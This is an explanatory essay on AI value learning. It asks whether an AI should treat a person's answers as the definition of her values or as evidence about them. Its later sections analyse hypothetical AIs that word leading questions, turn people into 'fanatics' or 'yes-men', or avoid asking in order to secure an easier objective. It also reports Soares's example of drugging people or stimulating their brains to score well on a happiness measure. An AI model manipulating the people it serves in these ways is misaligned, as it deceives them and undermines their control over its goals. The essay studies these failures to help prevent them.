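# Defining a person's values by their answers, and the incentive for an AI to manipulate the answers

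## Working out what a person values by asking them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on a person's behalf needs to know what the person values. One approach is to define her values by her answers to the system's questions. If she says she prefers A to B, the system treats A as better. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this method in 2016 and classed it as a proxy measure, something observable that stands in for what we care about. Answers are easy to collect, but a system designed to satisfy them can also succeed by changing them, and Armstrong expected this to be easier than satisfying the original answers.

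### Reward functions and value learning

The obvious alternative is to write down the person's values. In AI research this means writing a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of events a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. Many authors say "utility function" instead. Rohin Shah writes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that the choice of term makes no real difference, provided the function may depend on the whole history of events. The rule for a chess program is short, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody knows how to write the rule for "look after this patient".

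*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to show how specifying an objective can go wrong. Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a powerful one to maximise the happiness recognised. Soares objects that the powerful system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. If the programmers required real humans, the system could drug them, and if drugs were also forbidden, it could directly stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, because it would still be maximising the same measure. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares cites a more general point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme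 values, and we may care about one of those.

Greater intelligence does not solve this problem either. A system that can work out what its programmers meant has no motive to act on it unless they built that motive in. Soares observes that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

His way out is an indirect one. No programmer can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples. Value learning applies the same thought to values: the AI works out its reward function from people instead of receiving it from programmers. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on the online forum where much of this discussion took place, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey in 2011. Dewey's agent holds a pool of candidate functions and gives each a probability in the light of everything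 it has done and observed so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected value across the pool:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_U P(U \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a]$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *U* runs over the candidate functions and *a* over the available actions.

Suppose an AI controls Nora's alarm clock and must either wake her at six for a run or let her sleep. It considers two reward functions. Under the first, the run is worth 10 and the extra sleep 4. Under the second, the run is worth 0 and the sleep 6. If the AI gives the first function a probability of 0.7, waking her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and letting her sleep has 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, so it wakes her. If new evidence swaps the two probabilities, the expected values become 3 and 5.4, so it lets her sleep. The AI's choice therefore depends on the rule that turns what Nora says and does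 into probabilities.

That rule is hard to choose because Nora's answer, like most people's, depends on when she is asked. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, uses early exercise to illustrate this pattern, which psychologists call time inconsistency. Most people favour getting up to exercise when asked before bed, but not when asked again while it is cold and dark. Nora requests the alarm in the evening and usually switches it off at six.

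### Armstrong's four ways

In *What does an imperfect agent want?*, Armstrong (2016) sorts the ways of establishing human preferences into four categories: "assume true", "best fit", "proxy measures" and "modelled irrationality". He warns that some of them differ more in emphasis than in technique.

An AI that works by "assume true" supposes that Nora has a real reward function, knows it and acts on it. Armstrong's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also known as the assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate function, watches what the person does, revises the probabilities and acts on them. The person may choose some actions because they are informative, as a teacher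 would. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, states three principles for such machines: their only objective is to realise human preferences, they start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask Nora before it acts and to take her objections seriously, since they are information about the reward it is trying to increase. Similarly, the roboticist Anca Dragan says in the talk *Optimized Misalignment* that the reward function is in the person's head, and that what the person does and says is evidence about it.

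"Assume true" gives an awkward result for the alarm clock. Nora keeps switching the alarm off, which implies that she values sleep more, yet she requests the alarm every evening. An AI that assumes she is rational can always find a reason, such as that she enjoys both setting alarms and cancelling them. Armstrong describes this as overdosing on "revealed preferences", the preferences that a person's choices imply. A companion post of the same day, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, adds that the AI could just as legitimately trust her stated preferences and conclude that she values the run. CIRL's design doesn't favour either reading. Armstrong thinks the approach has one large advantage, which is that the AI sets out to discover a reward function and so has no incentive, at least initially, to manipulate the person. He thinks its large problem is that people have no access to a true reward function.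 This objection applies more to the model of the person than to the game, and a reader who replied to the companion post thought that better models of irrationality were a promising direction for CIRL.

"Best fit" drops the assumption that Nora knows her own reward function. The AI looks for the function that fits her best, under some constraint that stops it from fitting every random detail of her behaviour. Armstrong's own suggestion, which he calls vague, was to specify how complex human values are and accept only functions of that complexity. For Nora, the search might return "a run is worth more than sleep, except after a short night", which explains what she does on most mornings and which she may never have thought of. Armstrong's later paper with Mindermann, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proves that an observer who knows neither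 a person's values nor her degree of rationality cannot recover the values from what she does, even by preferring simpler explanations. If Nora switches off the alarm, for example, she may love sleep and pursue it competently, or she may love running and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her.

The AI needs some information from outside, and in "modelled irrationality" the programmers supply it explicitly by telling the AI which human biases exist and how to correct for them. If it knows that people give too much weight to discomfort in the next five minutes, it can attribute Nora's behaviour at six to that bias and conclude that she values the run. *Learning (meta-)preferences* sketches a version in which Nora makes the final decision about what counts as a bias. The AI splits her observed preferences into a reward function and a bias term, and it puts a factor in the bias term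 only if she herself, at some level, regards it as a bias, for example if she thinks, "I don't want the cold to decide this for me." Armstrong thought that an automated form of this approach might be the best of the four. He also thought that an AI with an accurate model of human irrationality could model what people know, which would let its designers define which statements are misleading.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop that last idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They propose that an AI should interpret a person's feedback in light of what the person believes the AI did. If Nora praises a morning because she wrongly thinks the alarm rang at seven, her praise is evidence that she likes it to ring at seven. The approach carries its own risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) point out in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*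 that an AI that has learned a person's irrationalities has also learned how to exploit them.

### The case for a proxy measure, and the case against

With a proxy measure, the AI describes the run and the extra hour of sleep to Nora, asks her which is better, and records her answer as the value. If she says "the run", the run counts as better, and the AI does not try to infer from her answer what else she might value.

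Armstrong notes that proxy measures "refer to a real thing in the real world". A person's answers are genuine data, and using them requires no impossible assumption about that person. But because the answers are a proxy, "the AI is directly incentivised to manipulate the outcome", and will find doing so much easier. He sees the opposite problem with "assume true", which aims the AI at the right target, though that target may not exist. The AI's incentive to manipulate the answers depends largely on whether they define Nora's values or only supply evidence about them.

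Armstrong's approach at the time helps explain the appeal of a definition. A central idea in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, the running index of proposals he began in March 2015, is that anyone who wants something from an AI must define it and then code it, and should not expect to get it some other way. A programmer might conceivably code "what Nora would say if asked", but not "what Nora truly wants". The same index lists the standard objections that defeat most safety proposals, including that humans can be "manipulated, hacked, or seduced".

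Even without manipulation, a person's answer depends on how the question is asked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a scheme in which researchers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the replies and have an AI optimise for what the model learned. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have limited knowledge and a range of biases, so according to the essay, some ways of asking are likely to produce better answers than others. Nora's answer, for example, reverses depending on the time of day.

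One possible response is to trust only one kind of answer. In the discussion under Shah's post, a commenter suggested that the AI first learn how a person wants her life to go while she works out her values, and then learn her values only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most but could still be false. The commenter agreed that it was false in his own case.

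A more radical objection, which applies to all four of Armstrong's ways, is that preferences don't adequately represent human values (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). If this is right, even a complete and honest record of which outcomes Nora prefers would not adequately represent what she values.

### The "extremely abstract model"

Armstrong's example of a proxy measure is his own "extremely abstract model of human preferences". This is almost certainly *Abstract model of human bias*, which fits in title and content and which LessWrong lists under his name for 6 July 2016, three weeks before the fourfold division. In that post, Armstrong credits an earlier one as part of the inspiration, probably *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* of 12 June 2016, in which the phrasing of a question determines whether people answer "Cake"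 or "Death".

The model represents a person as an algorithm, *H*. The AI can question *H* or correctly simulate the questioning. In each question, the AI describes two outcomes and asks which is better. It can choose among many logically equivalent descriptions, which could range from a paragraph to a ten-volume encyclopedia. For example, "Shall I wake you for the run you planned?" and "Shall I get you out of a warm bed at six to run in the rain?" might describe the same morning, but a person might well answer yes to one and no to the other.

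Armstrong then makes two assumptions about the AI's influence. The first is that the AI can get any answer from *H* by choosing the description it gives. The second is that the AI can, over time, turn *H* into a different algorithm that gives different answers, since people change through conversation and reflection even when everything they hear is true. He concludes that, under these assumptions, it is meaningless to say that *H* has preferences.

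To recover some meaning, he adds information from ordinary life, where people have limited power to manipulate each other and can often recognise manipulation. The AI receives examples of interactions that people agree are fair, honest and informative, and examples of bad ones. It may also receive the person's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences, such as Nora's wish that the cold should not decide for her.

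The model therefore defines less than Armstrong's later description of it implies. It defines an answer as something that depends on the person, the wording and the history of her dealings with the AI, but it has no rule for choosing which answers count as her values. Armstrong presents the post as a test for other people's theories of "true" preferences. He leaves it to those who build the theories to work out whether fair examples are enough to make the answers converge, and whether anyone would like the result. He also concedes that he has not defined "logically equivalent".

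One reader argued that a theory could supply the missing rule by building on the fact that manipulation takes a lot of optimisation, so a randomly chosen description will seldom be manipulative. The reply was that human bias and poor understanding might leave even the typical answer far from accurate. If the AI asked Nora the alarm question at ten in the evening in a thousand randomly chosen wordings, most of her answers would favour the run, and she would still switch off the alarm at six the next morning.

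## Answers as a definition of values and answers as evidence

Nora tells the AI in the evening that she wants to go for a run the next morning, but at six she switches off the alarm. Whether her evening answer was wrong depends on how the AI uses her answers. If it treats them as evidence, there is a true reward function *R*, which Nora has whether or not anyone asks about it. The AI estimates *R* by some procedure *P*, such as asking her questions, and the estimate can be wrong. If the AI instead treats the answers as a definition, Nora's values are whatever *P* returns. The result then can't be wrong, although *P* may still be a bad way to define her values.

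The two readings lead to different arithmetic. In the alarm example, the AI gave a probability of 0.7 to the reward function on which the run is worth more than the sleep. Suppose it also believes that Nora names the option she really values 80% of the time. If she says "the run", Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90$$

If she says "sleep", the probability falls to about 0.37. If the AI worded the question so that she would have said "the run" whatever she valued, her answer is equally likely under both functions and the probability stays at 0.7. An AI that takes her answer as a definition of her values doesn't adjust for the wording, so it treats "the run" as correct by definition even if the question was leading.

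### A teapot and a football match

Armstrong explains the distinction in *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017) by asking whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody can fully settle either question. Even a complete search of the solar system a century from now could miss a teapot that is there today but falls into the Sun before then. Argentina went through to the semi-finals, but the referee had allowed its first goal, which Maradona scored illegally with his hand.

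Still, most of us feel that the teapot question has a definite answer, almost certainly "no", because someone could have sent a probe to any given spot and looked. The match is different because we already know every relevant fact about it. We only have to choose whether "won" means the official result or a result within the rules. When Armstrong used the example again in a later post, a reader objected that the question was straightforward and linked to an account of the tournament. The reader is right if the official result defines victory, but whether it does is what's in dispute.

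Researchers often write that people have a true reward *R* and that they have found a procedure *P* for determining it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have supplied only *P*. To justify talking about *R*, they would have to show that it exists independently of *P*, as a teapot might. An AI that runs *P* behaves the same whether or not its designers talk about *R*, but Armstrong worries about how such talk affects the designers. If they believe in *R* and notice a flaw in *P*, they will try to make *P* more rational, or better at converging on *R*. They are less likely to ask whether *P* is a good definition of human values. That kind of question comes naturally with the football match. If the official result defines victory, a team can win by cheating that the referee conceals, and we can ask whether that is acceptable for our purposes. Armstrong says he found some of the problems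 with value-learning algorithms because he concentrated on *P* and treated *R* as non-existent.

A moral realist, who holds that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that we still need *R*, because calling one definition better than another requires a standard, and the obvious standard is the truth about what is valuable. Armstrong answers that even if the realist is right, nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of the true *R*, and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined, so the realist must still choose a *P* and look for its faults. That is good practical advice for a programmer, but it does not refute the realist. It also leaves Armstrong judging a definition by whether it suits our purposes, and people with different purposes may disagree about that.

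### The advantage of real data

Defining values by answers also has a practical appeal. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that none of the proposals for value learning had included a satisfactory definition of human values. A programmer who lets the answers define the values doesn't have to wait for such a definition or decide whether *R* exists, because the code uses only the recorded answers. Economists have long had a similar advantage because, as Sotala points out, they treat preferences as a black box and build models from people's choices without knowing the reasons for them.

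The drawback is that we often need the reasons when circumstances change. Sotala's example is the old rule of American law that a landowner also controlled everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Anyone who understood what land ownership was for could see that owners would lose little and travellers would gain a great deal, but someone who knew only that people preferred the old rule could not have worked this out. In the same way, the AI cannot work out from the answer "the run" what to do on the morning after Nora hurts her knee.

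Another limit of this kind of data is that survey researchers have no independent source against which to check people's opinions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual questions from opinion questions. A factual question, such as what someone's hourly pay was on 30 September, has a true answer that one could, at least in theory, find from another source. Researchers can therefore measure how well the question works. They know, for instance, that more people report having voted than the election returns show. To test an opinion question, they usually give two versions to comparable groups and see whether the results agree. When the results differ, researchers usually cannot tell from the experiment which version is better. An AI that treats Nora's answers as evidence of *R* has the same problem, because it has no independent source against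 which to check them.

### Why watching her is not enough

The AI might try to avoid the problem by ignoring what Nora says and studying what she does. Mindermann and Armstrong show precisely why this fails. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is her reward function and *p* is her planner, meaning everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. Together they produce her policy π, the action she takes in each situation:

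$$p(R) = \pi$$

The authors assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so that further observation cannot help. The AI then has to find the right pair among all those that produce π. Say Nora's policy is to set the alarm every evening and switch it off every morning. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the larger reward, but counts any reward that comes later at a third of its size | Run 10, sleep 4 | She values the run and gives in at six |
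| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting the alarm, 1 for switching it off, 0 for anything else | She is rational and likes doing both |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for setting the alarm, −1 for switching it off, 0 for anything else | She dislikes both and always acts against her own interests |
| Sets the alarm and switches it off whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She values nothing |

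In the first row, the run and the sleep are both in the future when Nora sets the alarm, so the planner discounts them equally and the run has the higher value. At six, the sleep is immediate and counts in full, as 4, while the benefit of the run is still in the future and is discounted to 3.3.

Most people would choose the first row. Mindermann and Armstrong show that a preference for simplicity would not lead an AI to choose it. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces Nora's policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows are close to that minimum because a program can build them from the policy with a few extra instructions. A program for the first row also has to specify her bias, which for real people takes a lot of information.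 Mindermann and Armstrong mention an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The proof depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture, supported by several informal arguments. Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program barely grows. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora wants the run or wants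 to avoid it.

The paper uses an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

To choose the first row, the AI needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the reward function or the planner that the AI cannot derive from observation. People must share many of these assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's aims and lapses and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's principle that no set of facts implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the same principle to choices between two options. The same recorded choice of A over B may come from a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to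 influence what the AI does in future.

### What asking adds

Speaking is also behaviour. Nora's policy includes what she would say in reply to every possible question, so the theorem applies to her answers too. A planner that ignores all rewards can account for her answers as easily as for what she does in the morning. Asking people about their values helps only if the AI also assumes that their answers tend to be true.

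This is a natural normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong first assumes only that people's statements of regret are accurate. If Nora says at eight in the morning, "I shouldn't have done that," and the AI believes her, it can reject the theory that she is rational and likes switching off alarms. "Why didn't I stop to think?" is more informative because it attributes the mistake to her planner. Armstrong then considers extending the assumption to everything people say about their values.

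A learning algorithm also needs to know how a reward function turns into an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems on people's judgements, designers usually assume that a person who compares two courses of events, A and B, prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where *R*(A) is the total reward in A. If A is better by 1, the person chooses it about 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, about 95% of the time.

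People may not answer in the way a learning algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip shows a drive that collects more points, and another shows a drive in which every decision is the best available. Someone who adds up points will prefer the first clip and someone who judges decisions will prefer the second, even if both people have the same reward function *R*. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will learn the wrong *R* from honest answers.

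The researchers then tried to change how people answered while keeping the reward function fixed. They showed some participants the relevant totals, trained others to use a particular method, and changed only the question for a third group. Each approach had a significant effect for at least one method of answering, although rewording the question worked only in some settings. These differences came from the interface and the training, but an AI that took the answers as a definition would have recorded them as differences in what people value.

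People also lie, to others and to themselves. One remedy is to train the AI to discount statements similar to those people have labelled as lies or half-truths, but Armstrong objects that the labels are themselves human answers. If the AI has reason to doubt Nora's "I want the run", it has as much reason to doubt her "I meant what I said about the run". If her sister labels the statements, the AI uses the sister's biases to assess Nora's. Adding more labels to check the first ones would raise the same problem.

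Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Slovic and Tversky, who asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known puzzle about gambles and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their view of what was rational. This suggests that the judgement the AI would use to correct people's answers can change in the same way as the answers.

Armstrong responds by treating the whole arrangement as *P*: the statements, the statements about those statements, and the machine learning that combines them. He thinks this definition of human values is not completely useless but "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

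Armstrong looks for something better in the way people decide what counts as a bias. In a typical anchoring experiment, people who hear a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who hear a low one. Hardly anyone concludes that people value products at prices close to numbers they have just heard. In a second version, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and Armstrong would bet that the compliments raise the offers. In a third, everyone also knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Something other than the product affects the price in all three versions, yet Armstrong calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He separates the cases by what he thinks people care about, which includes insults and reputation but not random numbers.

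A reader of the post applied this to the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves her poorer. The money pump is a standard demonstration of irrationality, but it doesn't show that she is irrational if she enjoys making the trades.

Armstrong therefore suggests that people first identify the emotions and the stories about themselves that they consider important. The AI would learn to recognise these before interpreting answers and asking its own questions. He concedes that this still relies on human answers, as all training does, and that the stories are inconsistent. He suspects that this approach would be more stable than letting the AI draw its own categories from the answers, but he offers no test of it.

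### When the order of the questions changes the answer

The answers discussed so far were wrong, or at least suspect, because of something about the person. Answers can also depend on how the questions are asked, even when nobody has lied or made an obvious mistake. Armstrong's main example, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), is a survey in which interviewers asked Americans whether Communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. The order of the two questions greatly affected the answers.

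Armstrong dates the survey to 1950, when Hyman and Sheatsley published it. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the experiment to 1948 and gives 37% and 73% for the Communist journalists, where Armstrong gives 36% and 73%. The figures below for the American journalists are Armstrong's. Researchers repeated the experiment in 1980, and *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) gives counts that allow a comparison. The column labels in Smith's table contradict his text, and the figures here follow the text.

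| Percentage in favour of admitting | 1948, first question | 1948, second question | 1980, first question | 1980, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists to the US | 36 | 73 | 57 | 76 |
| American journalists to the USSR | 90 | 66 | 83 | 66 |

The effect was smaller in 1980 but still large. Smith found that nearly everyone who would admit the Communist journalists wanted the Americans admitted too, whichever question came first. Among those who would refuse the Communists, 40% supported admitting the Americans if that question came first and only 22% if it came second. This comparison is imperfect because the order also changed who refused the Communists, but it suggests that people who had just refused one side's journalists felt they should not demand access for their own.

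Stark and colleagues attribute effects like this to a norm of even-handedness. They expect an effect only if people accept the norm, favour one side over the other, and do not think of the norm until they reach the second question. Between 2013 and 2015, they surveyed 25,640 people in 12 countries, looking for such an effect in questions about whether unions and businesses should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. They also tested a pair of questions about abortion. Both effects appeared where the researchers expected them, and the abortion effect also appeared in some countries where they did not expect it.

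The abortion result is striking because so many people have firm views on the subject. In one American sample, 65% supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children when that question came first, but 55% did when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby. In two German samples the gap was about 21 percentage points. Some researchers think people take the later question to exclude birth defects. If so, they are answering a different question, and their values may be consistent. But when Bishop and colleagues asked people for their reasons, none mentioned birth defects. Another explanation is contrast, since wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason after people have considered a stronger one.

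Question order seems to affect few survey answers, although famous examples can make the problem look more common. Schwarz et al. (1992), in *Buffer Items*, cite a later analysis by Smith of 471 variations in two large American surveys, which suggested that context may affect only one question in every 40 to 60. The exceptions matter a good deal for defining values, though, because they include questions about liberty, fairness and abortion.

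### Preferences made on the spot

According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, answers can depend on the question because many people retrieve only a sample of their beliefs about an issue, and the sample contains too many of the beliefs that come to mind most easily. Earlier questions affect which beliefs those are. An American in 1948 might have held beliefs about both Soviet spies and fair treatment. A question about Communist journalists would bring the spies to mind, and a question about American journalists would bring fairness to mind.

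Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply several decades of this research to AI in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish between constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever seems relevant, and non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic made the case for constructed preferences in 1995. Some of the evidence comes from people who choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale, and from people who respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". The evidence for non-attitudes goes back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues, given months apart, were only weakly related.

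Ghafouri and colleagues then examined two collections of human ratings that researchers use to study AI systems. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers had not cancelled out. If ratings define what is harmful, nearly a fifth of those verdicts depend on whose ratings are included.

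They do not conclude that all preferences are like this. They expect a genuine preference to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with the person's other attitudes. Nora's preference for the run might pass every test except predicting what she does.

### Noisy reports or underdetermined values

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion from the 1948 survey. He supposes that some Americans were firmly committed to a free press or to national security, but that most held both values more weakly, and the first question made one of them more prominent. Their values on the matter were underdetermined, meaning that the facts about these people did not settle the answer. He compares asking what they "really" thought about Communist journalists to asking whether Argentina really won.

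Alternatively, they may have had a definite view that the questions measured badly. Unstable answers cannot rule this out, because people also give unstable answers about matters of fact, such as their family's income. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which interviewers asked about family income by naming one amount after another. When the interviewers started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of people reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and worked down.

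This reply works for values only if something in the person corresponds to the income. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts formed from situations in which we have received rewards, and that the brain may store the value of these concepts partly as positive or negative feeling. On this account, when Nora says she values the run, she is reporting a fact about her brain, accurately or not. Sotala calls the definition preliminary, and it might not remove the instability, because he expects the feelings to vary with a person's state. Rats, for example, normally dislike very salty tastes but like them when they are short of salt. Similarly, a perfect measurement of Nora's brain might show a preference for the run at ten in the evening and for the bed at six in the morning.

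If answers are noisy reports, the natural solution is to ask many times in different ways and take an average. Kalton and Schuman recommend something close to this: using several questions that differ in form, wording and context. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of one question for a finding. But the average also depends on how much weight each version receives. If half the 1948 interviews began with the question about Communist journalists, average support for admitting them would be about 55%. If three-quarters began that way, it would be about 45%. Tax records could show which weighting is closer to the truth for questions about income, but for the question about journalists, someone has to decide whether people should have fairness in mind when they answer.

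An intermediate view is that an unstable preference is weak but real. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that it can be reasonable to train an AI on it. They add two conditions: the person must have a preference in the first place, and the variation must come from considerations that matter to her, not from the surface wording or the order of presentation. We can apply the second condition only if we have already decided what ought to matter, as Armstrong did with the random number and the insult.

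The evidence fits a mixed picture better than either extreme. Many answers stay the same when the wording or order of the questions changes, and for these it makes little practical difference whether the AI treats them as evidence or as a definition. When two things a person cares about conflict and she has never had to rank them, treating her answer as a noisy report explains less, because nobody has identified what it reports. Such cases will probably become more common as the world changes. Armstrong points out that few people today care whether Richard the Lionheart neglected his feudal duties, and that his contemporaries did not worry much about medical lawsuits. Future political questions will be just as foreign to us, and our present values settle even less about them than about current ones.

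Someone therefore has to choose how to fill the gaps, and Armstrong insists that this choice is not neutral. He asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" A reader mentioned a legend that the Sumerians reconsidered major sober decisions while drunk and major drunk decisions while sober, and acted only when the two verdicts agreed. This is a procedure *P*, and not a bad one. But the result of any such procedure may depend on incidental details, such as which question came first, and Armstrong realised that a sufficiently powerful AI could arrange those details.

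## The incentive to shape the answers

An AI gains from arranging such details whenever its score depends on what people tell it. The argument that it will therefore shape their answers has five premises:

1. The person's answers fix the AI's objective.
2. The AI pursues that objective while answers are still coming in.
3. The AI's actions affect the answers.
4. Some answers give the AI an objective that is easier to satisfy.
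5. Moving the person to an easier answer costs the AI less than it gains.

If all five are true of an AI that maximises its expected score, it will shape the answers as soon as it can work out how, even if nobody programmed it to deceive people.

When answers define values, the first premise is true by design. Dewey gives the simplest case, an AI that completely trusts its programmers and assigns probability 1 to whichever reward function agrees with what they have said. The other premises depend on the situation.

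### Cake or death

The choice between cake and death comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, and Armstrong uses it throughout his work on value learning. In his example, an AI has two candidate reward functions, one that gives a point for each cake and another that gives a point for each death. The person's answer decides which function applies. The AI can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, so it can score 1 point if the person answers "cake" and 3 if the person answers "death".

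Suppose that a plain question gets the answer "cake" 90% of the time, and a leading question gets "death" 80% of the time. The expected scores are

$$\text{plain: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2 \qquad \text{leading: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.6$$

The AI asks the leading question whenever the extra cost is less than 1.4. More generally, it does so when

$$(q_L - q_P)\,(V_D - V_C) > c$$

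Here *q*<sub>L</sub> and *q*<sub>P</sub> are the probabilities of "death" after the leading and the plain question, *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>C</sub> are the highest scores the AI can get under the death and cake functions, and *c* is how much asking the leading question instead of the plain one lowers the AI's score. In the example, the left side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the wording doesn't affect the answer, or if the AI can score equally well under both functions, the left side is zero and the AI gains nothing by asking the leading question.

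The direction of the incentive can depend on an arbitrary feature of the reward functions. Suppose the designers add 5 points to every outcome under the cake function, without changing the person or the AI's ability to bake cakes. An AI that had only this function would behave as before, because all its options gain the same amount. But an AI whose function depends on the answer now scores 6 after "cake" and 3 after "death". Its expected score is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7 with the plain question and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 with the leading one. The AI would now give up to 2.1 points to avoid the leading question, and up to 0.3 points to replace the plain question with one that made "cake" certain.

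The designers could instead scale the functions so that the best available scores are equal. Dividing the death function by 3 does this, which makes each question worth 1. The balance lasts only while the AI's abilities stay the same. If it finds a way to bake two cakes, "cake" becomes worth 2 and the AI has a reason to seek that answer.

### Fanatics and yes-men

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* explores whether this sensitivity could serve as a test for manipulation. If an AI can't influence what people value, adding a constant to one candidate function doesn't change the AI's behaviour. So if the addition changes the values people end up with, the AI must be influencing them.

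The test works on an AI that can only turn people into fanatics, who hold one particular value whatever happens. In the example, the AI would produce fanatics for death, but once the designers added 5 points to the cake function, it would produce fanatics for cake instead.

But the AI might also produce yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. Suppose it doesn't yet know which option will be easier. There is a 50% chance that it will be able to either bake three cakes or cause one death, and a 50% chance that it will be able to either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A fanatic for death is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 on average. A yes-man is worth 3, because the AI can wait until it knows which option is easier and then suggest that one. Adding points to one function may change which kind of fanatic is better, but a yes-man who is no harder to produce is always at least as good as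 either. The AI can therefore produce yes-men both before and after the addition, in which case the test doesn't detect the manipulation.

### Refusing to ask

An AI can also avoid an inconvenient answer by not asking for it. In Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, this happens because of a mistake in the way the AI calculates. The AI gives each function a probability of 0.5 and can ask its programmer for free before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which its present mixture of values scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, whereas a cake would score only 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear either answer and will act on what it hears. But it still scores the result by its present mixture, so asking is worth

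$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1$$

and the AI doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive cake-or-death problem. The AI judges what it will do later by the values it has now, so the prospect of learning that cake is better counts as a loss.

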